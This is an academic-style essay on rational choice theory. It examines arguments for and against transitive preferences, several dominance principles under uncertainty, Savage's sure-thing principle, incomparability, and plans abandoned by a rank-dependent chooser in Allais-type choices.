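Cycles also conflict with two principles about gambles. Suppose a fair spinner has three equally likely results, and the same agent compares these gambles:

| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
| H | B | C | A |

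The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so G gives it something it prefers whatever the spinner shows. But each gamble offers a one-third chance of each prize. The contradiction comes from combining the cycle with these principles:

- Statewise dominance: if one gamble has a preferred outcome in every state, the agent prefers that gamble.
- Equivalence: if two gambles give the same chances of the same outcomes, the agent is indifferent between them.

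The agent prefers G to H by statewise dominance but is indifferent between them by equivalence, which is a contradiction. No one has offered the agent a trade, and it makes no later choices to predict.

To keep the cycle, the agent has to give up one of the principles. If it gives up equivalence, it will care which colour wins which prize, although the colours matter to it in no other way. It will also have a new cycle, because if K pays C on red, A on blue and B on green, dominance requires it to prefer G to H, H to K and K to G. If it gives up dominance instead, it can fail to prefer G to H while knowing that it would rather have G's prize whichever colour comes up. Equivalence is harder to give up for anyone who agrees with von Neumann and Morgenstern that preferences are relations between prospects, because G and H are then the same prospect.

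### The meaning of "better than"

Some philosophers think cycles can be ruled out without considering choice. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) takes the transitivity of "better than" to be a fact of logic. He argues that "has more of" is transitive for any property. If one river is wider than a second, and the second is wider than a stream, the first must be wider than the stream. Betterness is the comparative of goodness, so on his view it is transitive too.

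This is a claim about value, and Broome avoids assuming any substantive connection between what is better and what people prefer. To apply it to preferences, we need a further premise, for example that a rational agent prefers one option to another only if it judges the first to be better. Mr. S. might not accept this premise. He could say that he simply wants A more than B, B more than C and C more than A, without judging which job is best.

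Donald Davidson, who had co-written the story of Mr. S., later argued that transitivity is part of what makes an attitude a preference. He compared preferences with lengths. If "longer than" weren't transitive, we couldn't measure length, and it would be unclear what the phrase meant. Similarly, we can interpret someone as having preferences only if their attitudes are mostly consistent. This makes it hard to imagine an agent whose preferences are all cyclic, but we can easily interpret a person with one cycle among thousands of orderly preferences. The argument is also awkward for anyone who calls cyclic preferences irrational, because if cyclic attitudes aren't preferences, no one has cyclic preferences.

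### Long pains and small steps

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin challenge the idea that betterness has to be transitive. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* discusses a case of Rachels's in which outcome A is an intense pain. Each later outcome, from B to Z, is a slightly less intense pain than the one before but lasts 100 times as long, and Z is very mild. Each seems worse than the one before because the extra duration outweighs the small drop in intensity, but Z seems better than A.

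Temkin gives similar cases in *Rethinking the Good*. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he agrees with the common judgement that fifty people suffering a severe psychosis is worse than practically any number of people catching a slight cold. The judgements form a cycle if we also judge, at each small step down in severity, that a slightly milder harm to many more people is worse. Temkin concludes only that we might have to give up transitivity.

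Someone who keeps transitivity has to reject at least one of these judgements. They might deny that Z is better than A. If A lasts a year, 25 steps bring Z to 10⁵⁰ years, and no one has a reliable sense of how bad that would be. They would then have to say that a long enough mild pain is worse than agony. Or they might distrust the judgements about the small steps. When two pains are almost equally intense, we are tempted to treat them as equal and compare only their durations, but the small differences in intensity add up. They would then have to say that at some point a slightly milder pain lasting 100 times as long is no worse.

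Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, raises a similar problem for preferences. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. He can turn it up one setting at a time but never down, and each advance earns him $10,000 (as recounted in White 2017). He can't feel the difference between adjacent settings, so he always prefers the next one. At 1,000, though, he would be in so much pain that he would return all $10,000,000 to have the device turned off. Quinn thinks these preferences are reasonable and that the theory of rational choice should change to accommodate them. In his view, the man should decide in advance on a sensible place to stop, and stop there.

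Critics can question whether each step makes no difference. The self-torturer can tell setting 1,000 from setting 0, so some setting must be the lowest that he can tell from 0. He can't tell the setting just below it from 0, so he can detect a difference between these two adjacent settings by comparing each with 0. Gustafsson uses the same reasoning for cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps of sugar. If one lump tastes different from three but two lumps taste the same as three, the drinker can discover a difference between one lump and two.

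Another argument relies on addition. If the badness of the pain at 1,000 is the sum of what each step contributes, and that sum outweighs the money, then at least one step must add pain that outweighs its $10,000. Quinn's defender can deny that the pain divides into such parts, because what matters to the man is how he feels, and no single step changes that. But the defender must then explain how 1,000 steps, none of which changes how he feels, leave him in agony.

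### Winning on most criteria

Transitivity seems obvious partly because we imagine each option as having its own amount of goodness. Temkin calls this the Internal Aspects View, and the philosopher Daniel Munoz reports it as the leading explanation of transitivity's appeal. But he argues that the view doesn't guarantee transitivity, because an option's own features may give it several scores instead of one. For example, someone might rate three flats from 1 to 3 on price, size and location and, between any two, prefer the one that wins on more criteria.

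| Flat | Price | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on price and size, B beats C on price and location, and C beats A on size and location. The preferences form a cycle even though the scores stay the same in every comparison. Condorcet's paradox of voting has the same structure, with voters in place of criteria.

If the person added up the scores instead, each flat would get 6 and the cycle would disappear. The majority rule ignores the size of each win, so A's two narrow wins over B outweigh its large loss on location. This looks like a mistake if the scores measure real amounts on a common scale. But the person may only be able to rank the flats on each criterion, and then there are no amounts to add. Broome could still object that an option can win on most criteria without being better overall. Even so, the example shows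 that he needs more than the assumption that an option's merits don't depend on what we compare it with.

The same numbers can stand for prizes in three equally likely states. Someone who prefers the gamble that is likelier to pay more will again prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the preferred gamble has a two-thirds chance of paying more each time. Such cycles can also arise when the gambles are independent. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018) describes a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula published in 1959, in which three independent gambles form a circle and each beats the next with a probability above one half. For example, if three spinners are numbered (2, 4, 9), (1, 6, 8) and (3, 5, 7), each beats the next, and the last beats the first, with probability 5/9.

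### Regret

Regret theory gives a more developed defence of cycles, in which people care about how an outcome compares with what they would have got from the option they turned down. A regret function ψ(x, y) measures how a person feels about getting x when the alternative would have given y. It is zero when x and y are equal, rises with x and falls with y. In a common form of the theory, ψ(x, y) is the negative of ψ(y, x), and a person prefers one gamble to another if the probability-weighted average of ψ is positive.

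Suppose large differences matter disproportionately, so that ψ is the square of the difference, with a minus sign when the alternative would have been better. If the agent compares A with B, using the numbers above as prizes, the three states contribute 1, 1 and −4. The average is −2/3, so the agent prefers B to A. By the same calculation, it prefers C to B and A to C. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the majority cycle because the one large loss now outweighs the two small gains. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) uses a related idea, non-linear "differential utility functions", to argue that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases.

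The regretful agent knows that the three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes. It still rejects equivalence, because the state determines what it will wish it had chosen. It does satisfy statewise dominance, since ψ is positive whenever the chosen gamble turns out better. The known axioms for the theory reflect this. *Regret theory under fear of the unknown* (2021) gives a theorem that replaces transitivity with a weaker condition based on dominance.

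This is a coherent reason for rejecting equivalence, and it considerably weakens the argument from dominance. But the no-best-option argument still applies when all three gambles are available. Loomes and Sugden (1987) acknowledge in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that cycles raise the question of how to choose from sets of more than two options, and they generalise the theory to deal with it.

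### Redescribing the outcomes

Regret could also be part of the outcome. Winning 1 after turning down a gamble that paid 3 might count as a different outcome from winning 1 after turning down one that paid 2. The agent would then face different options in each comparison, so it would no longer be ranking the same three gambles in a circle.

The same move removes the cycle in Broome's example of Maurice, who chooses between home, Rome and mountaineering. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, splits staying at home into two outcomes, since it looks cowardly only when the alternative was mountaineering. Maurice then ranks four outcomes, from best to worst: home instead of Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering.

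In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, the cyclic preferences are even harder to fault. A guest chooses a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples and the host will get the other one, the guest politely takes the small one. The natural explanation is that taking the large apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking the large apple instead of an orange.

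But this method can remove any cycle. If we label each option with its alternative, the original agent prefers A-instead-of-B to B-instead-of-A, B-instead-of-C to C-instead-of-B, and C-instead-of-A to A-instead-of-C. These three preferences involve six different outcomes, so no two of them share an outcome and they can't violate transitivity. Broome calls this the emptiness problem.

Broome suggests two possible limits. One is essentially Gustafsson's, which counts outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows any distinction between outcomes, but requires agents to be indifferent when the distinction gives them no reason for a preference. Under either limit, Maurice's preferences are cyclic unless it is reasonable to care about cowardice.

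Both limits are a problem for anyone who holds, following Hume, that rationality requires people to be consistent but never to want any particular thing. The philosopher James Dreier tried to avoid them with a test that uses only Maurice's own preferences. Maurice imagines choosing between mountaineering and "home when the alternative was Rome". No one could face this choice, but on this test, if he would pick home, he cares about the difference and his preferences are rational.

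Mamou uses two invented travellers to argue that the test can fail agents whose preferences make sense and pass others for an irrelevant reason. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for her the special comparison is between Rome and home, because visiting Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She needn't prefer home to mountaineering in Dreier's imagined choice, so she can fail the test. Alanis has Mauricette's reasons but happens to give the answer Dreier wants, so she passes, although her answer has nothing to do with why her choices form a cycle. Dreier could test every such imagined comparison, but Mamou thinks this would be too demanding of agents and still wouldn't explain which differences matter to them.

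Mamou thinks decision theory assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent and does not address whether that description is legitimate. This defends the Humean against Broome's argument by moving the problem outside decision theory. Someone still has to decide whether Maurice's four outcomes are the right ones before anyone can say that he violates transitivity.

### Indifference that isn't transitive

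The arguments so far concern cycles of strict preference. An agent can also violate transitivity without a cycle, like the coffee drinker who notices two extra lumps of sugar but not one. The no-best-option argument doesn't apply here, because the drinker can take three lumps and prefer no other option to that.

In 2010 Gustafsson found a way to turn this pattern into a cycle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, presents it with options a, b and c, where the agent is indifferent between a and b and between b and c but prefers a to c. A gamble pays one of these options in each of three states:

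| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | a | b | c |
| L₂ | b | c | a |
| L₃ | c | a | b |

Gustafsson uses a stronger dominance principle than the one above. An agent prefers one gamble to another if its outcome is preferred in at least one state with positive probability and no worse in any other state. L₂ is better than L₁ in state 3 and equally good elsewhere. L₃ is better than L₂ in state 2, and L₁ is better than L₃ in state 1. The agent therefore prefers L₃ to L₂, L₂ to L₁ and L₁ to L₃. This cycle makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump and leaves no best option among the three gambles.

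Mongin accepts the dominance principle but doubts that it always applies. The agent might believe that state 1 has no chance of occurring, whatever the theorist says about the device. It would then have no reason to prefer L₁ to L₃, and the cycle would break. Mongin calls the remaining preferences a well-behaved ordering. This seems too generous, because L₁ and L₃ are equally good in both remaining states, and if the agent is therefore indifferent between them, its preferences are still intransitive, though no longer cyclic.

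His more serious objection is that preferences may depend on the state. He imagines a climber choosing among Mont Blanc (4,810 metres) and two lower peaks (4,633 and 4,061 metres). The climber would find all three equally dull in excellent condition and equally horrendous in poor condition. In fair condition, he prefers the highest to the lowest but cannot tell either from the middle one. If the three states are his possible conditions a year from now, the gambles differ in value only in the state where he is in fair condition. He prefers L₂ to L₁ but is indifferent between L₃ and each of the others, so there is no cycle.

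Mongin argues that replacing these states with the colours on a roulette wheel doesn't help, because a state has to settle everything the climber is uncertain about. That gives nine combinations of colour and fitness, and his preferences still vary within each colour. Gustafsson's defender could answer that if the wheel has no bearing on the climber's fitness, learning the colour shouldn't change the preferences he had before the spin. But dominance would then have to apply to preferences that already average over his possible conditions, which goes beyond comparing outcomes state by state. Mongin concludes that the argument is valid but "restricted in scope", which seems right. It works for agents whose tastes don't vary with the state, and the coffee drinker is probably one of them.

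### An ordering is not yet expected utility

Even if all these arguments succeed, they establish very little of expected utility theory. Complete and transitive preferences form an ordering, a ranking from best to worst that allows ties. Broome notes that being an ordering is only one structural feature of betterness, and the same is true of preferences. For example, an agent could rank prospects purely by their worst outcomes and never violate transitivity.

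Transitivity seemed to have stronger implications for preferences based on regret. Bikhchandani and Segal published a theorem in 2011 stating that if such preferences are complete, transitive, continuous and monotonic, they must maximise expected utility. *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"* (2024) disputes this result. Even if the theorem holds, it applies only to agents whose preferences are based on regret.

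None of these arguments works against the rank-dependent chooser, because it can take a prospect with the highest V from any finite set. If a gamble pays $5 million, $1 million and nothing in three equally likely states, the chooser values it at (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9 regardless of which state pays which prize. It is therefore indifferent between gambles that the majority rule and the squared regret function each rank in a cycle. It also prefers A to B and D to C in the Allais choices, which no expected utility maximizer can do.

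## Dominance between options under uncertainty

An agent with complete and transitive preferences can still prefer one bet to another that pays more whatever happens. Dominance principles forbid such preferences. The weaker principles are hard to reject but permit many attitudes to risk, including the rank-dependent chooser's, while the stronger ones come close to requiring expected utility theory.

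### Statewise, stochastic and event-wise dominance

The argument that cycles conflict with dominance relied on the idea that an agent should prefer a gamble that turns out better in every state. The following principles extend this idea, starting with the weakest.

- Statewise dominance: prefer X to Y if X's outcome is at least as preferable in every state, and preferred in some state that might occur.
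- Stochastic dominance: prefer X to Y if, for every outcome level, X gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some level it gives a higher chance.
- Event-wise dominance: divide the states into events. Prefer X to Y if X is at least as preferable given each event, and preferred given at least one that might occur.

Suppose a fair coin decides what two bets pay.

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
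|---|---|---|
| X | $20 | $11 |
| Y | $10 | $20 |

X dominates Y stochastically but not statewise. Y pays more on tails, but X is certain to pay at least $11, whereas Y has only an even chance of doing so, and both have an even chance of paying $20. An agent that cares only about the prizes and their chances shouldn't mind if Y's heads and tails prizes are swapped. Y would then pay $20 on heads and $10 on tails, and X would dominate it statewise. Stochastic dominance thus follows from statewise dominance together with equivalence, the other principle in the argument about cycles.

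Event-wise dominance includes statewise dominance, because an event can consist of a single state. It therefore implies stochastic dominance for an agent that accepts equivalence. It also covers more cases, because X can be preferable given an event even though Y does better in some states within that event.

Comparing options state by state is unreliable when the choice affects which state comes about. Whether she passes or fails her exam, a student might prefer to have spent the evening at a party rather than studying. Going to the party then seems to dominate studying, but studying makes her more likely to pass. Dominance arguments therefore require states that don't depend on the choice.

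In Newcomb's problem, people disagree about what it means for something to depend on a choice. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Whatever the prediction was, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists accept this dominance argument because the choice can't change what is in the closed box. Evidential decision theorists reject it because the choice is strong evidence about what is in the box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. Coin flips and lotteries avoid this dispute because the choice neither affects their outcomes nor gives evidence about them.

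### Weighting each probability separately

Suppose an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by the square of its probability and adds up the results. It values a sure outcome with utility 1 at 1, but it values an even chance of 1 or 1.1 at

0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1.1 = 0.525.

It therefore prefers the sure 1, although the gamble never gives less and gives more half the time. It would even prefer a sure 0.6, which is worse than the gamble in every state.

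The fault arises because the weights add up to only one half, so splitting an outcome into two slightly different ones removes much of its value. If the agent used square roots instead of squares, the weights would add up to more than 1. It would then value an even chance of 1 or 0.9 at about 1.34 and prefer this gamble to a sure 1.

Only weights equal to the probabilities themselves avoid this problem. Let w(p) be the weight on a probability p, and suppose an outcome with utility 1 has probability p + q. If w(p) + w(q) is less than w(p + q), the agent will turn down a tiny bonus in the part with probability q. If the sum is greater than w(p + q), the agent will welcome a tiny loss there. To avoid both, w(p) + w(q) must always equal w(p + q), and the only increasing function that satisfies this and gives certainty a weight of 1 is w(p) = p.

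In 1982 the economist John Quiggin published a theory that avoids the problem by weighting the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, rather than the chance of each separate outcome. The rank-dependent chooser, which works this way, is certain of at least 1 from the same gamble and has an even chance of a further 0.1. It values the gamble at 1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.025, so it prefers the gamble to the sure 1. The better outcome gets a weight of 1/4 and the worse one gets the remaining 3/4. An outcome's weight depends on its rank, but the weights always add up to 1.

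The chooser never violates stochastic dominance. If X dominates Y, then for every outcome better than the worst, X gives at least as high a chance as Y of a result at least that good, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance. Squaring these chances doesn't change which is higher, so X has the higher value of V.

### How much stochastic dominance permits

Stochastic dominance does not rank the options in either Allais choice. A gives a higher chance than B of getting at least $1 million, but B gives a higher chance of $5 million. The same is true of C and D. The chooser can therefore take A and D, violating independence, without preferring a dominated option.

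*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears 2024) points out that many theories of risk satisfy stochastic dominance, including expected utility theory, rank-dependent theories and a form of weighted-linear utility theory. An expected utility maximiser satisfies it exactly when they prefer the certainty of a better outcome to the certainty of a worse one, so the principle places no further limit on their attitude to risk. It rules out ranking prospects purely by their worst outcomes, because someone who ranked them that way would be indifferent between a sure 1 and an even chance of 1 or 1.1. But it can't establish expected utility theory, since a chooser can satisfy it without having an expected utility representation.

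### Savage's sure-thing principle

The statistician Leonard Savage based his version of expected utility theory on a stronger idea. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) quotes an example in which a businessman is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy, even though he doesn't know who will win.

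Savage left this principle informal and used it to motivate two of his axioms:

- P2: if two acts have the same outcomes outside some event, the preference between them doesn't depend on what those shared outcomes are.
- P3: an agent finds one outcome at least as preferable as another exactly when it would rather have, or would as soon have, that outcome in any given event that might occur, with everything else the same.

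P2 resembles independence but applies to acts rather than prospects. Under P2, as under independence, the last column of the Allais table shouldn't affect the agent's choices.

Baccelli and Hartmann show that, if preferences are complete and transitive, axiom P3 is equivalent to a form of statewise dominance. Under the same assumption, axiom P2 is equivalent to a principle they describe as "interim" dominance, which applies to events that may leave some uncertainty.

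The proof from P2 changes an act one event at a time. Suppose the businessman prefers buying if the Democrat wins and also if the Republican wins. Consider a hybrid act that has the outcomes of not buying if the Democrat wins and those of buying if the Republican wins. Buying and the hybrid differ only if the Democrat wins, so P2 implies that he prefers buying to the hybrid, whatever outcomes they share if the Republican wins. The hybrid and not buying differ only if the Republican wins, so by the same reasoning he prefers the hybrid to not buying. By transitivity, he prefers buying to not buying.

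The full sure-thing principle combines both kinds of reasoning. Suppose there is also an independent candidate. Buying turns out better if the Republican or the independent wins, and worse if the Democrat wins. But given that either the Democrat or the independent wins, the businessman prefers to buy. He can compare outcomes directly for the Republican, and use his preference under uncertainty for the other two. Baccelli and Hartmann give a principle that implies he should buy, which neither P2 nor P3 would justify alone.

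P2 and P3 don't imply each other. Someone who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in the rain, and sunglasses to an umbrella in the sun, can satisfy P2 but violate P3. The chooser satisfies P3 but violates P2. Baccelli and Hartmann therefore caution against taking the claim that P2 is "stronger" than statewise dominance to mean that P2 logically implies it. Event-wise dominance, as defined above, does imply statewise dominance, because it treats a preference given a single state as a preference between the outcomes in that state.

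Most of the controversy concerns P2. Baccelli and Hartmann find that, for acts with finitely many possible outcomes, P3 can be replaced by a very weak principle based on "obvious dominance" if P2 and Savage's other axioms are in place. The principle's main clause is that one act is at least as preferable as another if its worst outcome is at least as preferable as the other's best. Few people would object to this principle, and the chooser satisfies it, so the chooser's disagreement with Savage is about P2.

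### Does event-wise dominance beg the question?

The chooser violates event-wise dominance in the Allais choices. If the random number is between 1 and 11, the choice is between A's sure $1 million and B's 10/11 chance of $5 million, and the chooser prefers B. If the number is above 11, both options pay $1 million. Event-wise dominance therefore requires the chooser to prefer B overall, but the chooser prefers A.

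Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, argues that people who think risk aversion can be rational have good reason to reject this requirement. He uses another pair of options, whose prizes depend on which of 100 tickets someone draws:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | nothing | $3,500 | nothing |
| Safer | $2,400 | $2,400 | nothing |

If a risk-averse person knew that the ticket was between 1 and 34, they might take the safer option to be sure of $2,400. If they knew it was higher, they would be indifferent. But if they didn't know the ticket, they might take the risky option, because they could easily get nothing with either option.

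Event-wise dominance implies that this is a mistake. Stefánsson replies that the person has a reason to prefer the risky option, because it pays more on tickets 2 to 34. Statewise dominance is plausible because there seems to be no possible reason to choose an option that never turns out better. This reasoning doesn't support event-wise dominance, which can forbid an option that would turn out better in many states. It is also unclear why the verdict should depend on dividing the tickets into 1–34 and 35–100, when separating ticket 1 from tickets 2–34 would remove the dominance.

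Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, describes certainty and hope as global properties of an option, which arise only from its outcomes in all the states taken together. For example, A is certain to pay $1 million only because it pays that amount on every number from 1 to 100. If it is rational to care about such properties, examining events one at a time leaves out something that matters.

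Stefánsson also shows that event-wise dominance implies Savage's P2 if the agent has complete preferences given each event. Suppose two acts share their outcomes outside some event, and the agent weakly prefers one of them overall. The agent must also weakly prefer that act given the event, or event-wise dominance would reverse the overall preference. Changing the shared outcomes doesn't affect this preference given the event, so it can't reverse the overall preference. Anyone who rejects P2 because of the Allais choices has therefore rejected event-wise dominance too, and arguing against them from event-wise dominance begs the question.

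The same principle is behind a well-known argument by the economist Paul Samuelson. He offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The package has an average gain of $5,000 and only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of losing money. Suppose, though, that the colleague would refuse a single bet at any level of wealth the package could bring him to along the way. In Stefánsson's reconstruction, the argument then proceeds as follows:

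1. Whatever the outcome of the first 99 bets, the colleague would prefer not to add another.
2. By event-wise dominance, he should prefer a package of 99 bets to a package of 100.
3. The same reasoning applies to 98 bets and 99, and so on down to no bets and one.
4. By transitivity, he should prefer no bets to 100.

Statewise dominance wouldn't support step 2, because the extra bet wins in half the states. The colleague can therefore avoid the conclusion by rejecting event-wise dominance. But he would also have to explain why he considers the single bet by itself. As Stefánsson acknowledges, agents who violate event-wise dominance may refuse a bet when they consider it alone but accept it when they consider it together with all the other bets they will face in life.

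This shows that event-wise dominance needs an independent defence, not that it is false. The usual strategy is to suppose that the agent learns whether an event has occurred and then chooses again, which shifts the dispute to choices made in stages.

### Opaque sweetening

Dominance causes a different problem for agents with preferential gaps. Take again the agent that can't compare an apple with an orange, even if one of them comes with a penny. A fair coin decides what it gets from these gambles:

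| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | Apple plus a penny | Orange plus a penny |
| Plain | Orange | Apple |

On heads, the sweetened gamble gives an apple plus a penny and the plain one gives an orange. On tails, the sweetened gamble gives an orange plus a penny and the plain one gives an apple. The agent has no preference between the two prizes in either case, so it seems that it needn't prefer the sweetened gamble. But the sweetened gamble stochastically dominates the plain one, because both give an even chance of each fruit and only the sweetened one adds a penny.

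The philosopher Caspar Hare presented this problem, known as opaque sweetening, in 2010. The argument that an agent need not prefer the sweetened gamble relies on a principle that Tarsney and colleagues call statewise negative dominance. Roughly, an agent shouldn't prefer one gamble to another unless they prefer its outcome in at least one state. Hare rejects the principle, but several other philosophers accept it and deny that the agent must take the extra penny.

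Hare's side seems to have the better argument. If the plain gamble's prizes are swapped between heads and tails, each prize keeps the same chance, and the sweetened gamble then gives the same fruit as the swapped one plus a penny in both states. An agent who denies that the sweetened gamble is preferable must either care which fruit goes with heads, which would defeat much of the point of the example, or reject statewise dominance or transitivity.

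Gaps also make it necessary to state statewise dominance carefully. It might seem enough that one gamble is preferred in some state and not dispreferred in any. But Tarsney and colleagues warn that this version leads to cycles, as these gambles show:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| K | Apple | Orange minus a penny |
| L | Apple minus a penny | Apple |
| M | Orange | Apple minus a penny |
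| N | Orange minus a penny | Orange |

The agent prefers K's outcome to L's on heads, L's to M's on tails, M's to N's on heads, and N's to K's on tails. In each comparison, the agent has a preferential gap between the outcomes in the other state, meaning that neither is at least as preferred as the other. The correct dominance principle therefore doesn't apply to any of these pairs, because it requires the dominant gamble's outcome to be at least as preferred in every state.

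The definition of stochastic dominance also needs repair. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, reports a problem found by the philosopher Jeffrey Russell. Suppose one lottery gives slightly more than a 2/3 chance of two apples and two oranges, and otherwise nothing. Another gives equal chances of two apples, two oranges, or two of each. The agent prefers having more of either fruit but can't compare two apples with two oranges. Under the usual definition, the first lottery dominates, because it gives a higher chance of doing at least as well as each of the second lottery's outcomes. Yet it has almost a 1/3 chance of giving nothing, while the second lottery always gives some fruit. Under the repaired definition, one lottery dominates another only if equal portions of their probability can be paired so that the dominant lottery's outcome is at least as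 preferable in every pair. The first lottery fails this test because its chance of nothing must be paired with a chance of some fruit.

### Negative dominance and independence

Negative dominance is weaker than statewise negative dominance and avoids the conflict with stochastic dominance. Under negative dominance, an agent should prefer one prospect to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes don't have to occur in the same state. In Hare's case, the principle permits a preference for the sweetened gamble, because the agent prefers an apple plus a penny to an apple.

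Negative dominance is hardly controversial for agents with complete preferences. It only implies that they shouldn't prefer X to Y if every outcome of Y is at least as preferable as every outcome of X. But it has surprising consequences for agents with gaps in their preferences. Lederman imagines someone who has no preference either way between keeping what they have and trading two oranges for four apples. They have a similar gap about trading two apples for four oranges. An even chance of these trades gives an average gain of one apple and one orange, which sounds attractive. But the person will end up with one of these trades, and they prefer neither to what they have, so negative dominance implies that they shouldn't prefer the lottery either.

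Lederman proves that this verdict conflicts with independence if the person is neutral about risks that involve only one kind of fruit. With four pieces of fruit at stake, the proof is as follows:

1. The person is indifferent between no change and an even chance of gaining or losing four apples. The same is true of oranges.
2. By independence, they are also indifferent between no change and a lottery with a 1/4 chance of each of these gains and losses.
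3. Add four oranges to the outcome where they lose four apples, and four apples to the outcome where they lose four oranges. By independence, they prefer the improved lottery to no change.
4. In two of the four outcomes they now gain four oranges, and they either lose four apples or keep the same number. They are indifferent between an even chance of these outcomes and gaining four oranges while losing two apples. The other two outcomes are similarly worth a gain of four apples and a loss of two oranges.
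5. By independence, they must prefer an even chance of the two trades to no change, which violates negative dominance.

The neutrality assumption simplifies the arithmetic, but Lederman shows that much weaker assumptions lead to the same conflict. An agent with such gaps must therefore give up either independence or negative dominance, and someone who accepts both principles has an argument against the gaps.

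Lederman explores giving up independence. He proves that negative dominance, stochastic dominance and gaps are consistent with one another, and that the agent can still value a lottery at its average when the agent can compare all its possible outcomes. But he acknowledges that his theory violates independence in an unfamiliar way. People who choose A and D in the Allais case can point to the certainty of A, but nothing like that explains why mixing two lotteries that are each worth exactly nothing should produce one that isn't. The more common approach keeps independence by using a set of utility functions and preferring one lottery to another only if it has higher expected utility on every function in the set, but this generally violates negative dominance.

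### Gaps in what is good for people

Tarsney and colleagues use negative dominance to argue against gaps in value. Suppose an artist's life and a banker's life are incomparable, even if the artist earns $1,000 more. A coin toss decides the lives of two people:

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ann is an artist, Ben is a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben is an artist |
| Sweetened | Ann is a better-paid artist, Ben is an artist | Both are bankers |

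The sweetened lottery gives Ann a better prospect and Ben an equally good one, so it seems better overall. But neither of its possible outcomes is better than either outcome of the plain lottery, since every comparison requires comparing an artist's life with a banker's for at least one person. Negative dominance therefore implies that the sweetened lottery isn't better. If we accept negative dominance and the principle that improving people's prospects makes a lottery better, we have to deny that the lives are incomparable.

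Some egalitarians already reject the principle about people's prospects. They may prefer a lottery in which two people do equally well or equally badly to one that gives each a slightly better prospect but guarantees inequality. One can also doubt that a lottery has any value for someone apart from the value of the life it actually gives them. Tarsney and colleagues consider both objections reasonable, but note that neither has any special connection with incomparability.

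They think people who believe in incomparability would more naturally reject negative dominance. If we filled the gap in the ranking by placing the artist's life at least as high as the banker's, the sweetened lottery's outcome on heads would be better than either outcome of the plain one. If we ranked the banker's life higher, the sweetened lottery's outcome on tails would be. Some outcome of the sweetened lottery is therefore better however we fill the gap, though which one depends on how we fill it. Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing negative dominance with a principle that requires only this. The same reply works for Lederman's fruit example. If an apple is worth at least as much as an orange, gaining four apples for two oranges is an improvement, and otherwise gaining four oranges for two apples is.

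A case in which we can compare every outcome also suggests that one of the principles must be limited. In Tarsney and colleagues' example, the first group has one possible person, the next has two, the next four and so on. A random process decides how many groups exist. In the first lottery, everyone in the last group to exist has a life worth −1 and everyone else has a life worth +1, so the total is always −1. The second lottery reverses these values, so its total is always +1. With suitable probabilities, each person who exists has a 2/3 chance of a good life in the first lottery but only a 1/3 chance in the second. The first lottery therefore gives everyone a better prospect but always has a worse total. If a higher total makes an outcome better, the two principles conflict. But this case involves infinitely many possible outcomes, and the weaker replacement for negative dominance also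 fails there.

When there are finitely many outcomes, the weaker principle looks like a good reply if a gap is a ranking we haven't settled but could settle in more than one way. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the artist's life and the banker's life are incomparable, because on that view no way of filling the gap is correct.

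## Choices made in stages: broken plans and refused information

Critics of the Allais answers can't rely on event-wise dominance alone, so they turn to choices made in stages. An agent's preferences before it learns whether an event has occurred may conflict with its preferences afterward. If they do, the agent may abandon its own plans, pay to avoid its later choices, or refuse free information.

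### A plan that the chooser won't carry out

Suppose the random number in the Allais choices comes out in two steps. With a probability of 0.89 it is above 11, and the rank-dependent chooser gets $1 million. With a probability of 0.11 it is between 1 and 11, and the chooser then picks one of these:

- The sure million: $1 million for certain
- The gamble: a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing

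Before the draw, planning to take the sure million is equivalent to option A, because the chooser would get $1 million whatever happened. Planning to take the gamble is equivalent to option B. The chooser values them as follows:

| When the chooser compares them | Sure million | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw, as plans | 1 | 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901 |
| After learning that the number is 1–11 | 1 | 2 × (10/11)² ≈ 1.653 |

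The chooser plans to take the sure million, but when the time comes it takes the gamble. Its tastes haven't changed, since it uses the same utilities and squares the probabilities both times. The news makes the chance of $5 million about 9 times as large, and squaring makes that chance about 83 times as valuable, while the loss from risking the million grows only about 9 times.

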